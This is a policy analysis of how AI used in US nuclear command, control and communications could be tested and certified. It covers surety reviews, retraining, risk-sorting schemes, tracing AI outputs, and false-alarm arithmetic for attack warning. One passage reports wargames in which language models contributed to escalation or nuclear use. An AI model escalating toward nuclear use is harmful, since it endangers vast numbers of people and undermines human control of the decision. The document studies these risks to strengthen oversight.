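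Parts of NC3 used floppy disks until 2019, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. Machine learning must have seemed a distant prospect for equipment that old, which helps to explain why work on criteria started late. The equipment's age doesn't explain the lack of criteria for older forms of AI, which have been used in nuclear operations for decades, according to Mishra and Reiner's primer for the Institute for Security and Technology. It also becomes a weaker explanation each year as engineers design the digital replacements.

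AI could also enter NC3 without anyone labelling it as a proposal. For example, a contractor might update a program that sorts incoming reports and, among forty other changes, replace a fixed ranking rule with a learned one. The programme office might treat this as maintenance, so no one would ask whether the United States should use AI for that task. On ChinaTalk, Vaddi described AI as "slowly crawling" into nuclear decision support, but he named no system, and there is no documented public case of a learned function entering NC3 this way.

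The Air Force has partly closed this route for software that controls weapons. Its safety reviewers decide how much retesting an update needs, and they can require tests when several small changes might together affect a weapon's commands, even if the changes come in different releases. The explanation is more plausible for warning and planning software, most of which falls outside the manual's scope.

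### Pressure for speed, and a smaller test office

In November 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth said that "speed to delivery is now our organizing principle". He wanted the department to accept more risk when buying weapons so that forces would face less in operations.

This cannot be the original cause, because the February 2025 workshop found the gap only a month after the administration took office. Congress and the White House have also since ordered common methods for assessing AI, even while pressing for faster adoption.

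However, the drive for speed has reduced the department's capacity to test. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently judges for the Pentagon whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo of 27 May, Hegseth said that some of the office's functions were redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that he cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. Former officials interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but feared the loss of independent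 oversight.

The office has since recovered some of these posts. The staffing figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 posts in January 2026. The team for space and strategic warfare, probably the closest to NC3, fell from 14 posts to three and then rose to nine. Other losses may matter more for AI:

- The office closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies.
- Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though some left because they had finished testing or the department had cancelled them.
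- In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps in buying a weapon.
- Staff told GAO that they were covering more programmes, often outside their own expertise.

GAO also asked whether the office needs more secure workspace to oversee classified programmes, which would matter for most of NC3. GAO identified a risk that faults would go unnoticed but found no confirmed case, and it did not set out to examine AI testing in its review.

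The office's budget is also shrinking. A letter on GAO's review from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a news report that put the 2025 budget cut at 80%. Liang reports a proposed two-thirds cut for fiscal year 2027, which would come just as the Senate committee's draft gave the office more to test. Even if officials agreed on metrics, the office would have fewer people to measure them than it had in early 2025.

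### How nuclear surety certification works

The department already has a demanding way to review nuclear software. Its four nuclear surety standards require "positive measures" to:

- prevent a nuclear yield from weapons involved in accidents;
- prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon without proper authority;
- prevent inadvertent arming or launch;
- keep weapons secure.

The Air Force manual turns these standards into requirements for software. It focuses on "critical signals", the commands that ready a nuclear weapon for use or return it to a safe state. The office responsible for a weapon system must trace each signal from the person who starts it to the action on the weapon. For the most sensitive software, another organisation then carries out a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, which looks for sabotage as well as mistakes. This organisation must be independent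 of the developer in management, finances and technical work. It reads the source code, tests the program on realistic hardware, rebuilds it and compares the result bit for bit with what the developer delivered. The Air Force may then put only that certified version into service.

The manual also sets some design rules. For example, software must receive two distinct human affirmations before it issues the final launch or release command. Designers should avoid any system that readies a weapon by default and relies on an operator to stop it.

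This process is strict but covers only part of what an assessment of AI in NC3 would need. The surety standards mostly concern the "never" half of the always/never requirement. According to the manual, if a genuine command to use a weapon fails to get through, this affects reliability but generally not safety. A program that lost one launch order in ten could therefore meet the safety requirements and still be too unreliable for deterrence.

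The manual's scope is also narrow. It applies to software that handles data for targeting, arming, launching, releasing, authorising or monitoring the use of a weapon, and to some connected systems, but it does not list attack warning. It also exempts aircraft mission-planning software, on the grounds that an operator expresses human intent by entering the target data into the weapon system. If an AI planning tool recommended a target and an officer typed it in without checking it, the tool would still be exempt.

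### How AI test and evaluation works

Because a learned model has no readable rules, AI testers estimate its performance from samples. If a classifier that separates warheads from decoys gets 20 of 10,000 recorded or simulated objects wrong, its estimated error rate is 0.2%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between about 0.1% and 0.3%, but only for objects like those in the test.

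That last condition is especially hard to meet in NC3. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy there, asked in a debate reported by Breaking Defense what the training data for a nuclear war would be. Nobody has any, so developers have to use simulations and exercises instead. A model could perform well in peacetime for years and then fail in its first real crisis.

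Testing has to cover more than the model. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends simulated attacks on the system and trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. These trials can also measure rates, such as how often an operator accepts a wrong answer.

Nuclear surety reviewers and AI testers both try to stop developers from designing to the test. The Air Force forbids its independent reviewers to share their test procedures with the developer, and AI testers keep test data out of the training set. But surety reviewers decide whether a particular version meets every requirement, while AI testers report how often a model was right under stated conditions. A common framework would have to specify what error rate, if any, satisfies a requirement to "prevent" something.

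### What happens when a certified model is retrained

The conflict is easiest to see in software that the Air Force manual clearly covers. Some weapon systems combine readings from two navigation sources, such as an inertial system and a radar, into a single position. The manual says the software that combines them would most likely need the full cross-check analysis, because it helps confirm the target's location before the weapon can arm. A contractor might replace the existing formula with a small neural network and plan to retrain it every three months on new flight data.

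1. **Reading the code.** The reviewers can read the program that runs the network, which may be quite short. Most of the network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and there could be a million of them. The manual counts data files that affect a weapon system's operation as software, so the weights are presumably in scope. It also expects reviewers to be able to audit source code easily, and a list of a million numbers doesn't allow that.
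2. **Looking for unintended behaviour.** In an ordinary program, reviewers can follow each rule to see what it does. With the network they must rely largely on tests, although mathematical methods can sometimes prove limited properties of small networks. They could ask for an exemption, which the manual calls a deviation, but would have to justify it without an agreed error threshold.
3. **Checking the delivered copy.** This step is easier. If the contractor freezes the weights, the reviewers can compare the files bit for bit. Rebuilding the network from its training data is harder, because a second training run often produces slightly different weights.
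4. **Putting it into service.** If the Air Force accepts the evidence, it can field that exact version. A learned model can therefore fit the fixed-design rule as long as nobody changes it.
5. **Retraining.** Three months later the contractor retrains the network. The program around it is the same, but nearly every weight has changed. The Air Force allows lighter retesting only when an update leaves the nuclear code alone and is unlikely to affect nuclear functions. Here the update changes the critical part itself, so the new version would probably need the full analysis again, including a check of every component that interfaces with it.

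The Air Force would then have three choices. It could freeze the network, which would become less accurate if the sensors or flying conditions changed. It could certify every version, but if each review took nine months, the newest certified network would always be about three versions out of date. Or it could certify the retraining process and accept any new version that stayed within set limits on a secret test. The third choice would combine the two traditions, but it would need agreed metrics and thresholds, which don't yet exist in public.

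The manual also forbids software that can modify its own instructions, which could rule out a network that keeps learning during operations. A developer might argue that weights are data rather than instructions, but a reviewer could reply that changing the weights changes what the program does.

Frequent updating is possible in principle. A 2022 revision added mandatory rules for continuous delivery, the practice of releasing software in small, frequent updates. In June 2025 the Air Force was rewriting the whole manual and expected to publish it later that year, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025). No new edition appears to be public as of early December 2026.

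### The case that existing safeguards are enough

A defender of the present system could argue that no new framework is needed. Surety reviewers can already reject software they don't understand, and nuclear commanders have strong reasons to be cautious. Vaddi argues that the safety culture built up over recent decades has made false alarms and accidents like those of the Cold War much less likely. Reviewing each tool separately might also be better than using a common framework, since a warning classifier and a maintenance predictor have little in common.

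This argument is persuasive for software that arms or launches weapons. A learned model would struggle to pass the Air Force's review, so the Air Force probably wouldn't use it. But the published surety rules mostly don't apply to warning and decision support, where analysts expect AI to arrive first, so the argument is much weaker there. Vaddi's examples of progress include safer explosives in warheads and the retirement of liquid-fuelled missiles. They show that the nuclear services can learn from accidents, but they are changes to hardware whose behaviour engineers understand well. General Cotton also said in 2024 that research needed to map the cascading risks and unexpected behaviour that AI could bring to nuclear decisions, which suggests he didn't consider the existing safeguards sufficient.

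Adequate criteria might also exist in classified form, and some kinds of public evidence would make that more or less likely:

- STRATCOM could tell Congress that it has criteria for AI in warning and decision support, and name the responsible office and the date of approval without revealing the thresholds. Testimony that no such document exists would settle the question the other way.
- A new edition of the Air Force manual could include tests for learned models. This would support the view that certification can adapt, at least for weapon-control software.
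- GAO or the department's Inspector General could examine whether programme offices use the same criteria, and publish the answer while keeping the details secret.

An audit now under way comes close to the last of these. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened a review of how well the department reduces cybersecurity risks in high-risk NC3 systems. A public summary might show whether the offices that own these systems apply a common standard to cybersecurity, a risk they have known about for years. If they don't, a shared but secret standard for AI would seem less likely.

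## Sorting proposals by function and consequence

Even a standard that every office accepted couldn't treat all AI in NC3 alike, because the risk depends on a model's weaknesses and how it is used. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, gives the example of a computer-vision model whose reasoning nobody can follow. The risk is high if the model is prone to confident errors or vulnerable to cyberattack and a warning centre relies on it without a separate check. The model could be beneficial if its developers can largely fix those weaknesses and another system does the same job alongside it.

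### The unit of assessment

What a reviewer can usefully assess is one model, performing one function, for one set of users, with one path from its output to a nuclear decision. Each part needs a fairly strict meaning:

- The model is a particular version. A retrained network counts as a new model, because its errors may have changed.
- The function is a specific task, such as telling rocket plumes from sunlit cloud. "Situation monitoring" is far too broad.
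- The users are the people who rely on the output, with the training and time they actually have.
- The path is the series of people and programs that handle the output before it affects a warning assessment, an alert level, a list of options or an order.

The department may need to assess more than one use of the same program. For example, a program might find mobile missile launchers in satellite images. An analyst using it to write a yearly estimate of an adversary's arsenal can spend a week checking the results, while a watch officer who needs to know whether the launchers are leaving their bases may have ten minutes.

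The drawback is the number of reviews. A tool with three versions, two functions and four groups of users has 24 combinations, not counting the paths. Much of the evidence would carry over, since an accuracy test on the same kind of image is valid for both the analyst and the watch officer. The reviewer would only have to redo the part about who sees the output, how long they have and what they do with it.

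### Attributes that separate high risk from low

Published work on AI and nuclear weapons suggests six attributes for sorting these units:

- **NC3 function:** nearly every scheme starts here, because the function shows which decisions an error could affect.
- **Severity of an error:** this is the worst plausible result, on either side of the always/never requirement, if people believe a wrong output.
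- **Time available to check the output:** Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that people may struggle to notice an error in AI-processed warning data, or to work out their own answer, in the time they have.
- **Availability of real data:** the shortage is worse for some tasks than for others. Sensors have recorded many ballistic missile launches, but there is little flight data on hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets.
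- **Reversibility:** operators can withdraw a warning, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Hruby and Miller raise this mainly for weapons, citing a proposal to ban or limit fully autonomous nuclear weapons that nobody could recall or redirect in a crisis.
- **Type of AI:** rule-based programs, trained classifiers and language models need different tests.

It seems safer to start with severity, time and reversibility. If an error could be catastrophic and nobody could catch or undo it in time, the proposal is high-risk however good the model is. The other three attributes help a reviewer estimate how likely the error is and decide what evidence to ask for. Adding all six attributes into one score would be a mistake, because good marks on data and type of AI could offset the risk of a catastrophic error that nobody has time to catch.

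### The European Leadership Network's scheme and its moratorium

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023) contains the most detailed public scheme for sorting proposals. It is a study for the European Leadership Network, a think tank whose members are present and former European leaders. The scheme assesses the technology on five points: how transparent the model is, how many kinds of task it can handle, how well it performs, how it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. Reliability includes confident errors, cyber weaknesses and whether people can steer the model. The scheme also classifies the model's place in NC3 by four levels of impact and three of autonomy. The autonomy levels are automation of a single task, systems that leave crucial decisions to people, and systems that act alone.

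Saltini calls this an initial concept, and it has no weights and no rule for combining the halves. It is also unclear whether a higher score on some measures means more risk or less. She associates better performance and wider abilities with new risks, which makes sense for a general-purpose model that people might trust too readily. But for a narrow warning classifier, better performance on a sound test should usually count in its favour.

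Saltini proposes that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop putting cutting-edge deep-learning models, particularly language models, into the NC3 areas with the highest integration risks. The pause would last until the technology is "entirely interpretable" and its technical risks are solved. But nobody has defined which areas have the "highest" risks, which could mean only automatic retaliation or could also include advice during a crisis. The condition for ending the pause may also be impossible to meet, since Saltini notes in a 2025 brief that no current technique makes large models interpretable without some loss of performance.

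The 2025 brief suggests a different threshold, that "a failure of AI should never result in catastrophic consequences". Reviewers would then assess the model's technical attributes, its role within or next to NC3, and the level of human control and redundancy around it. This is a better way to sort proposals, because an imperfect model can pass if other safeguards contain its failures. But no test can prove that a failure will never be catastrophic, so in practice a reviewer would need a numerical limit on the risk.

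### The other schemes

Hruby and Miller wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. Hruby is a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They plot each use of AI by its benefit and risk, then colour it by its effect on strategic stability. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) defines strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them.

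| Use of AI | Saltini's impact level (2023) | Hruby and Miller's judgement (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing communication routes | Low | Least risk, most beneficial and stabilising |
| Cyber defence | Moderate | Same group as communication routes |
| Analysing sensor data | Moderate | Likely stabilising with present warning sensors if the risks are under control; more complicated with new ones |
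| Spotting launch preparations | High | Destabilising if it exposes mobile missiles |
| Suggesting courses of action | High | "Relatively low risk" in the summary, more guarded in the final comparison |
| Automatic retaliation | Very high | Highest risk; states should avoid it |

Both schemes rank message routing among the safest uses, which is reasonable for a program that recommends routes to an engineer. An agent that can cut off relays on its own authority should be ranked as riskier, because it could block a genuine order.

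The Institute for Security and Technology's 2025 primer, by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, divides the field by function rather than risk, into strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting. Su and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), use the same three areas but count communications as part of decision support. A tool that routes messages would therefore share a category with one that proposes nuclear strikes, although the two need quite different reviews.

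Agreement among these schemes is weaker evidence than it looks, because Saltini wrote one and co-wrote another, and Su and colleagues cite both works for their three areas. The SIPRI study's more distinctive contribution is its scope, which extends beyond NC3 to AI that threatens an adversary's ability to retaliate and AI in non-nuclear weapons.

### Why they disagree about early warning

Early warning gets the widest range of ratings, partly because the term covers different tasks. Processing infrared data after a launch takes seconds or minutes. Searching for signs that an adversary is preparing to launch can take days. This leaves more time for checking, but the evidence is much more ambiguous. Saltini rates the analysis of sensor data as moderate and the detection of launch preparations as high. Su and colleagues place both under strategic warning.

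The schemes also cover different dangers. Saltini is mostly concerned with AI failures, while Hruby and Miller also consider the effects of AI that works. If AI made today's satellites and radars faster and more accurate, leaders might gain time, which Hruby and Miller expect to be stabilising. If it also allowed the United States to find mobile missiles before launch, a country that depends on those missiles might fear losing them and adopt a policy of launching early. Reducing the AI's errors wouldn't remove this danger and could increase it.

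The rating can depend heavily on who is judging. The United States sees software that tracks hypersonic missiles as a source of earlier warning, but Hruby and Miller expect Russia to see it as part of a missile defence that could stop Russian retaliation. A reviewer who looks only at test results would miss this disagreement.

The danger of a warning tool also depends on launch policy. Su and colleagues warn that a false alarm from AI could be catastrophic if leaders are prepared to launch before an incoming strike lands. The same tool would be less dangerous if leaders planned to wait for confirmed detonations. The United States keeps the option of launching under attack, so a moderate rating looks too low for any warning tool whose error could reach the President without an independent check. Saltini's scheme might produce a higher overall rating, because an unreliable model would count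 against the proposal in the technology half. But the scheme has no rule for combining its two halves, so two reviewers could apply it correctly and reach different overall ratings.

### Sorting three proposals inside NC3

A **predictive maintenance** model reads inspection records and sensor data from ICBMs and predicts which parts will fail. Saltini's scheme would rate this as low impact if it counts as monitoring system health, or moderate if it counts as logistics. The maintenance crews who use the model can check its predictions by opening the missile. They normally have days to do so, and they can reverse a mistaken repair. There should be plenty of real data on common faults, though much less on rare ones.

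A low rating is right as long as the crews keep to their normal inspections. If the Air Force used the model to justify fewer inspections, a type of fault it can't detect could remain in many missiles at once. A prediction also matters more if it automatically changes the number of missiles STRATCOM counts as ready than if it goes only to a workshop, because planners rely on that number when they prepare options.

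**Machine-learning fusion of warning sensors** merges infrared and radar data into a single picture for the warning crew. Either a false alarm or a missed attack could be catastrophic. Hruby and Miller put the time for a decision during an ICBM attack at about 15 minutes, and the crew would have only a fraction of that to check the program's output. Developers could use real recordings of test launches, but there are none of a large attack.

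The rating depends on how the program's output reaches the crew. If the display shows the program's assessment alongside the separate infrared and radar evidence, an error might confuse the crew, but they could check it against that evidence. This arrangement might justify a moderate rating. If the merged picture replaces the separate displays, a single fault could corrupt what looks like agreement between two independent sensors. That makes the proposal high-risk, even if the model is identical.

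Participants in Saltini's 2023 crisis exercises also wanted separate warning systems that didn't all depend on the same AI data sources. Hruby and Miller report that General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, argued in 2020 that people should supervise missile detection rather than approve each result, so that detection could run at machine speed. Changing the crew's role in this way would call for a new assessment even if nothing else changed.

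**A language model that drafts strike options.** The schemes conflict most directly on this case. Saltini rates suggesting courses of action in a crisis as high-impact, and a language model is the kind of AI she wants to pause. Hruby and Miller, in their summary, call AI for decision support relatively low-risk. Their rating shouldn't be applied to a language model, because they were writing in August 2021, before ChatGPT, and had in mind tools for combining data and calculating the effects of possible responses. They also doubted that generating options needed AI at all.

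Most published tests of language models in this role are wargames. Su and colleagues cite several in which the models contributed to escalation or nuclear use. Saltini describes one with five models, but notes that the researchers used them as released and that further training might change their behaviour. These wargames are good evidence that a reviewer should test for escalation, but poor evidence of how often a current model, built for the task and working with trained planners, would escalate.

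Planners and lawyers would have months to check options that the model drafts in peacetime, but only minutes to check revisions it makes during an attack. Even in peacetime, people find it easier to spot a mistake in a draft than to notice that a good option is missing. As a partial remedy, Hruby and Miller suggest requiring every AI tool of this kind to include non-nuclear responses. A reviewer could easily check that such options appear, but judging whether they are realistic takes an expert. Using the model to revise options during an attack is clearly high-risk. Using it to draft them in peacetime might be acceptable if planners wrote their own list before seeing the model's.

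### The tool that no one calls NC3

Suppose a regional command buys a program to find military vehicles in drone video and satellite images. It is meant for conventional operations. No nuclear office paid for it, and it isn't on any list of NC3 systems.

During a crisis, the program marks a column of fuel lorries as mobile missile launchers. An analyst with hundreds of detections to review accepts the result and enters it into a shared map of the region. The entry gives the vehicles' location and type but does not show that a model identified them. An intelligence officer at STRATCOM sees launchers leaving their base and reports possible launch preparations. Commanders raise the alert level and start reviewing strike options. The adversary sees the higher alert and disperses its real launchers, which appears to confirm the original report.

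The program in this example did what Saltini's 2023 scheme calls identifying prelaunch activities, which she rates as high-impact. But the software is not part of NC3 as people usually understand it, so a reviewer who begins by asking whether it belongs to an NC3 system will answer no and end the review there.

The example is hypothetical, but US plans include the connection it relies on. In 2020 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that NC3 would operate in "significant elements" of the new command network for conventional forces and that each would have to inform the other. Hruby and Miller concluded that NC3 would probably connect to a system that uses AI, whether or not NC3 itself used any. They warned that faulty analysis from conventional tools could enter NC3 and called for quick, thorough validation of what the two exchange. Saltini's 2025 brief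 also includes systems next to NC3, such as intelligence platforms, but gives no test for which systems are close enough to count. Senator Gillibrand's bill has the same weakness, since officials could argue either way about whether the vehicle finder is a use "relating to" NC3.

### A rule that follows the output

A rule that classifies AI by where its output goes would cover this tool. If people or programs use the output to assess an attack, set nuclear alert levels, prepare nuclear options or carry out orders, someone must assess the AI for that use, no matter which office bought it or why.

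The Air Force already requires a trace of each critical signal forward to the weapon. This rule would need a similar trace in the other direction, from the decision back to its sources. It could work in three steps:

1. Each nuclear warning, planning and command centre keeps a list of the feeds it receives and finds out which of them contain AI output.
2. Every AI-generated item carries a label with the model's version, its confidence and the name of any person who checked it. The label stays attached when the item moves to another system.
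3. A new connection triggers a review, even if the software at both ends is unchanged.

Under this rule, the regional command could use its vehicle finder for conventional work without a nuclear review. STRATCOM couldn't treat the results as evidence of launch preparations until someone had assessed that use. STRATCOM might still have to look at them in an emergency, but the officer would know from the label to seek another source.

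Taken literally, the rule would cover too much, because commanders also look at weather forecasts, commercial satellite images and news reports, many of which now involve some AI. A sensible cut-off is whether a wrong output, if people believed it, could change a nuclear assessment, alert level, option or order before an independent source corrected it. This would exclude most weather forecasts but include one that planners used to predict where fallout would land. Informal paths are harder to cover, because an officer may repeat an AI summary over the telephone, where software can't label it. Staff at the receiving centre would need to make a habit of asking where a claim came from.

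The rule would also miss cases where a conventional weapon influences an adversary's nuclear decision. Su and colleagues describe India's use of BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance in May 2025, when one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. AI may not have been the main problem, since Pakistan would have faced the same question if a missile with older guidance had been aimed at the same base. A US review of AI in NC3 couldn't reasonably cover every conventional weapon that might frighten another nuclear state, so those who plan conventional strikes would have to consider that danger separately.

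## Measuring errors in attack warning

Once a reviewer has rated a warning tool as high-risk, the next step is to find out how often it would raise false alarms and how often it would miss real attacks. The tool gives one verdict, attack or no attack, at the end of each assessment period, which the examples below assume lasts ten minutes. The false-alarm rate is the share of periods without an attack in which the tool reports one. The missed-attack rate is the share of real attacks that the tool fails to report in time.

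A developer should also define "in time" by stating both rates for a given delay after launch. A program that waits several minutes for a radar track will make fewer mistakes than one that reports after sixty seconds using only infrared data, but it leaves less time to respond.

### The trade-off between the two rates

Suppose a program reports a launch when an infrared source exceeds a certain brightness. If its operators lower that threshold, the program will detect dimmer rocket motors and be less likely to miss a launch, but fires and sunlit clouds will trigger more false alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater to the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the balance between missed launches and false alarms "a continuing problem".

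A claim such as "90% fewer false alarms" therefore means little alone, because anyone can achieve it by raising the threshold. It is more useful to compare false-alarm rates at the same missed-attack rate. Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile. Agahi gives neither rate, so the software could be better at identifying missiles or could just be applying a higher threshold.

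Overall accuracy is an even worse measure. If an attack occurs in one period out of 10 million, a program that never raises an alarm is right 99.99999% of the time.

The reviewer also has to decide what counts as an alarm. In 1979 the US warning centres held 1,544 routine "missile display conferences", the first step in evaluating warning data, and another 78 about detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Hart and Goldwater list four events in those 18 months that led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior officers. None led to a "missile attack conference", which brings in the President. The reviewer could therefore count 147, four or zero false alarms, depending on the stage chosen. A filter that removed half of the 147 would have saved the crews some work, but it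 might not have prevented any of the four.

### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

In a hypothetical example, the chance of an attack in any ten-minute period is 1 in 10 million. A sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 periods without an attack. On average, there would be an attack about once in 190 years and a false alarm about once every two years.

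Of 10 billion periods, about 1,000 contain an attack, and the sensor reports 999 of those. The quiet periods produce about 100,000 false alarms. Only 999 of the roughly 101,000 alarms, or about 1%, are real, even though the sensor is very accurate.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of numbers. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

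P(attack, given an alarm) = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The rule is more useful for a review when written in terms of odds. The odds of an attack after the alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, *d*/*f*, which is 99,900 here. Testers can, in principle, estimate this ratio because it depends only on how the sensor behaves, but they can't measure *p*, which is a judgement about the intentions of other governments.

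That judgement greatly affects what an alarm implies. If officials believed during a severe crisis that the chance of an attack in the next ten minutes was 1 in 1,000, the same alarm from the same sensor would imply about a 99% chance of attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 could have had worse outcomes if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

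A crisis may also make the sensor less reliable. Both sides move forces, hold exercises and perhaps jam each other's radars, all of which can produce signals that are rare in peacetime. If the false-alarm rate rose tenfold, the 99% would fall to about 91%. A tool's peacetime record can therefore make its alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in a crisis, when they matter most.

### What a second sensor adds, and how a shared fault removes it

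A warning system could add a second sensor of the same quality and raise an alarm only if both sensors report an attack. If the sensors are independent, a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. The chance that both give a false alarm in the same quiet period is then 1 in 100,000 multiplied by 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 billion. About 99.9% of alarms would then be for real attacks. But the system would miss an attack if either sensor missed it, so the missed-attack rate would roughly double.

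A common-cause failure is one fault that makes supposedly independent parts fail together. Suppose that a bad software update or a fault in shared equipment makes both sensors falsely report an attack once in a million periods. That is a tenth as often as a single sensor gives a false alarm, but 10,000 times as often as two independent sensors would do so by coincidence. These failures would cause nearly all the false alarms from both sensors, and the chance that an alarm from both is real would fall to about 9%.

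| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks missed | False alarms per quiet period | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | About 1% |
| Either of two independent sensors | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 | About 0.5% |
| Both of two independent sensors | 0.2% | 1 in 10 billion | About 99.9% |
| Both sensors, with a shared fault once in a million periods | 0.2% | 1 in a million | About 9% |

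This arithmetic is why the US uses two physically different kinds of sensor, a practice called dual phenomenology. A second infrared satellite would be a weaker check, because the same sunlit cloud could cause a false alarm in both. Hart and Goldwater called this practice a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the warning system.

A model that merges the infrared and radar data can undo this protection, because a fault in the model affects both. The model may also have learned to rely on only one sensor. If the infrared data were the better guide in training, it might give the radar almost no weight, and the crew would mistake the result for confirmation by both sensors. Testers can check for this by giving the model real infrared data with an empty radar channel. If the model still reports an attack with high confidence, the radar isn't providing much of a check.

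There is still a good case for merging the data. Saltini and colleagues expect AI that combines several sensors to reduce false positives. It could do so because reducing each sensor's reading to a yes or no discards useful information. A faint radar echo might not justify an alarm by itself, but it is strong evidence if it appears exactly where the infrared track predicts. A good model can use this information to reduce false alarms and missed attacks at the same time.

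As a compromise, the warning centre could show the merged estimate as extra information but still require each sensor to report an attack separately. An error in the model then couldn't create false agreement between the sensors. But the centre would lose part of the benefit of merging, because the faint echo still couldn't count towards an alarm.

Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, ask whether the United States should extend the two-sensor idea to software by requiring two AI systems with different algorithms and different training data. Adding a second system would help only to the extent that the two make different mistakes, which testers can measure. Suppose each system gets 100 of the same 10,000 test cases wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share about one. If they share 30, they have a common weakness. Systems from separate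 suppliers could still have a common weakness, for example if both systems were trained on attacks from the same government simulator.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose a tool has run through *n* trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were *r*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for *r*, which gives about 3/*n*. Zero failures in *n* trials therefore imply, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

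For the illustrative numbers, this means:

- To show a missed-attack rate below 0.1%, the tool must detect 3,000 attacks in a row.
- To show a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000, it must get through 300,000 quiet periods, or almost six years of ten-minute periods.
- To show that common-cause failures occur less than once in a million periods, it needs 3 million periods, or about 57 years.
- To show directly that two sensors raise a joint false alarm less than once in 10 billion periods, it would need about 570,000 years.

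A single failure also costs a lot. One false alarm in 300,000 trials raises the upper limit from 1 to about 1.6 in 100,000.

The false-alarm test is feasible because almost every moment of peacetime is a quiet period. The military could run a new tool alongside the existing system for years without letting anyone act on its output. If the tool can process data from older sensors, the military could also replay old recordings, which would be much quicker. Ten years of recordings contain about 525,000 ten-minute periods, which is enough for the test.

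A learned model makes this harder if its developer keeps retraining it. Three months of live running provides only about 13,000 periods, too few to show that the false-alarm rate is below about 1 in 4,400. A developer who retrained every three months would have to rely on replays for nearly all the evidence, and the replays would include no data from a newly launched satellite.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions in which the tool will operate. Ten-minute periods on the same cloudy afternoon are nearly the same trial repeated. Half a million periods might contain only a few thousand distinct combinations of weather, season and sun angle, so the upper limit that the trials can justify for the error rate would be higher than 3/*n*.

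Measuring errors also requires good records. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of how often computers or communications equipment sent out false information. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that this might happen two or three times a year. That is about one in every 20,000 ten-minute periods, or five times the false-alarm rate assumed for the sensor above. Not all of this false information would have looked like an attack, but a reviewer who tested only the sensors would have missed a large source of error.

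### Simulated attacks, unfamiliar conditions and stated confidence

Missed attacks are much harder to test for than false alarms. Recordings of test launches can show whether a tool detects a few missiles in good conditions. Testers need simulations to check whether it detects hundreds of missiles with decoys while some of its sensors are failing.

If a tool detects all of 300,000 simulated attacks, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on its error rate only for attacks from that simulator. Nobody knows how closely those attacks resemble a real one. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise during a real crisis. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

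Testers can at least look for signs that a tool has learned patterns that exist only in the simulator. They could train it on one simulator and test it on another that a separate team built. They could also remove every recording of one real missile type from the training data and then test the tool on that type. If its missed-launch rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, it would probably do badly against a new missile too. The result would help testers compare two tools, but it wouldn't be an estimate of the missed-attack rate in a war.

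Unfamiliar conditions cause false alarms too. In October 1960, a new early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. People quickly understood that the alarm was false, according to the National Security Archive's account. Testing the system on missiles, aircraft and satellites would not have revealed the problem unless the tests also included echoes from the moon.

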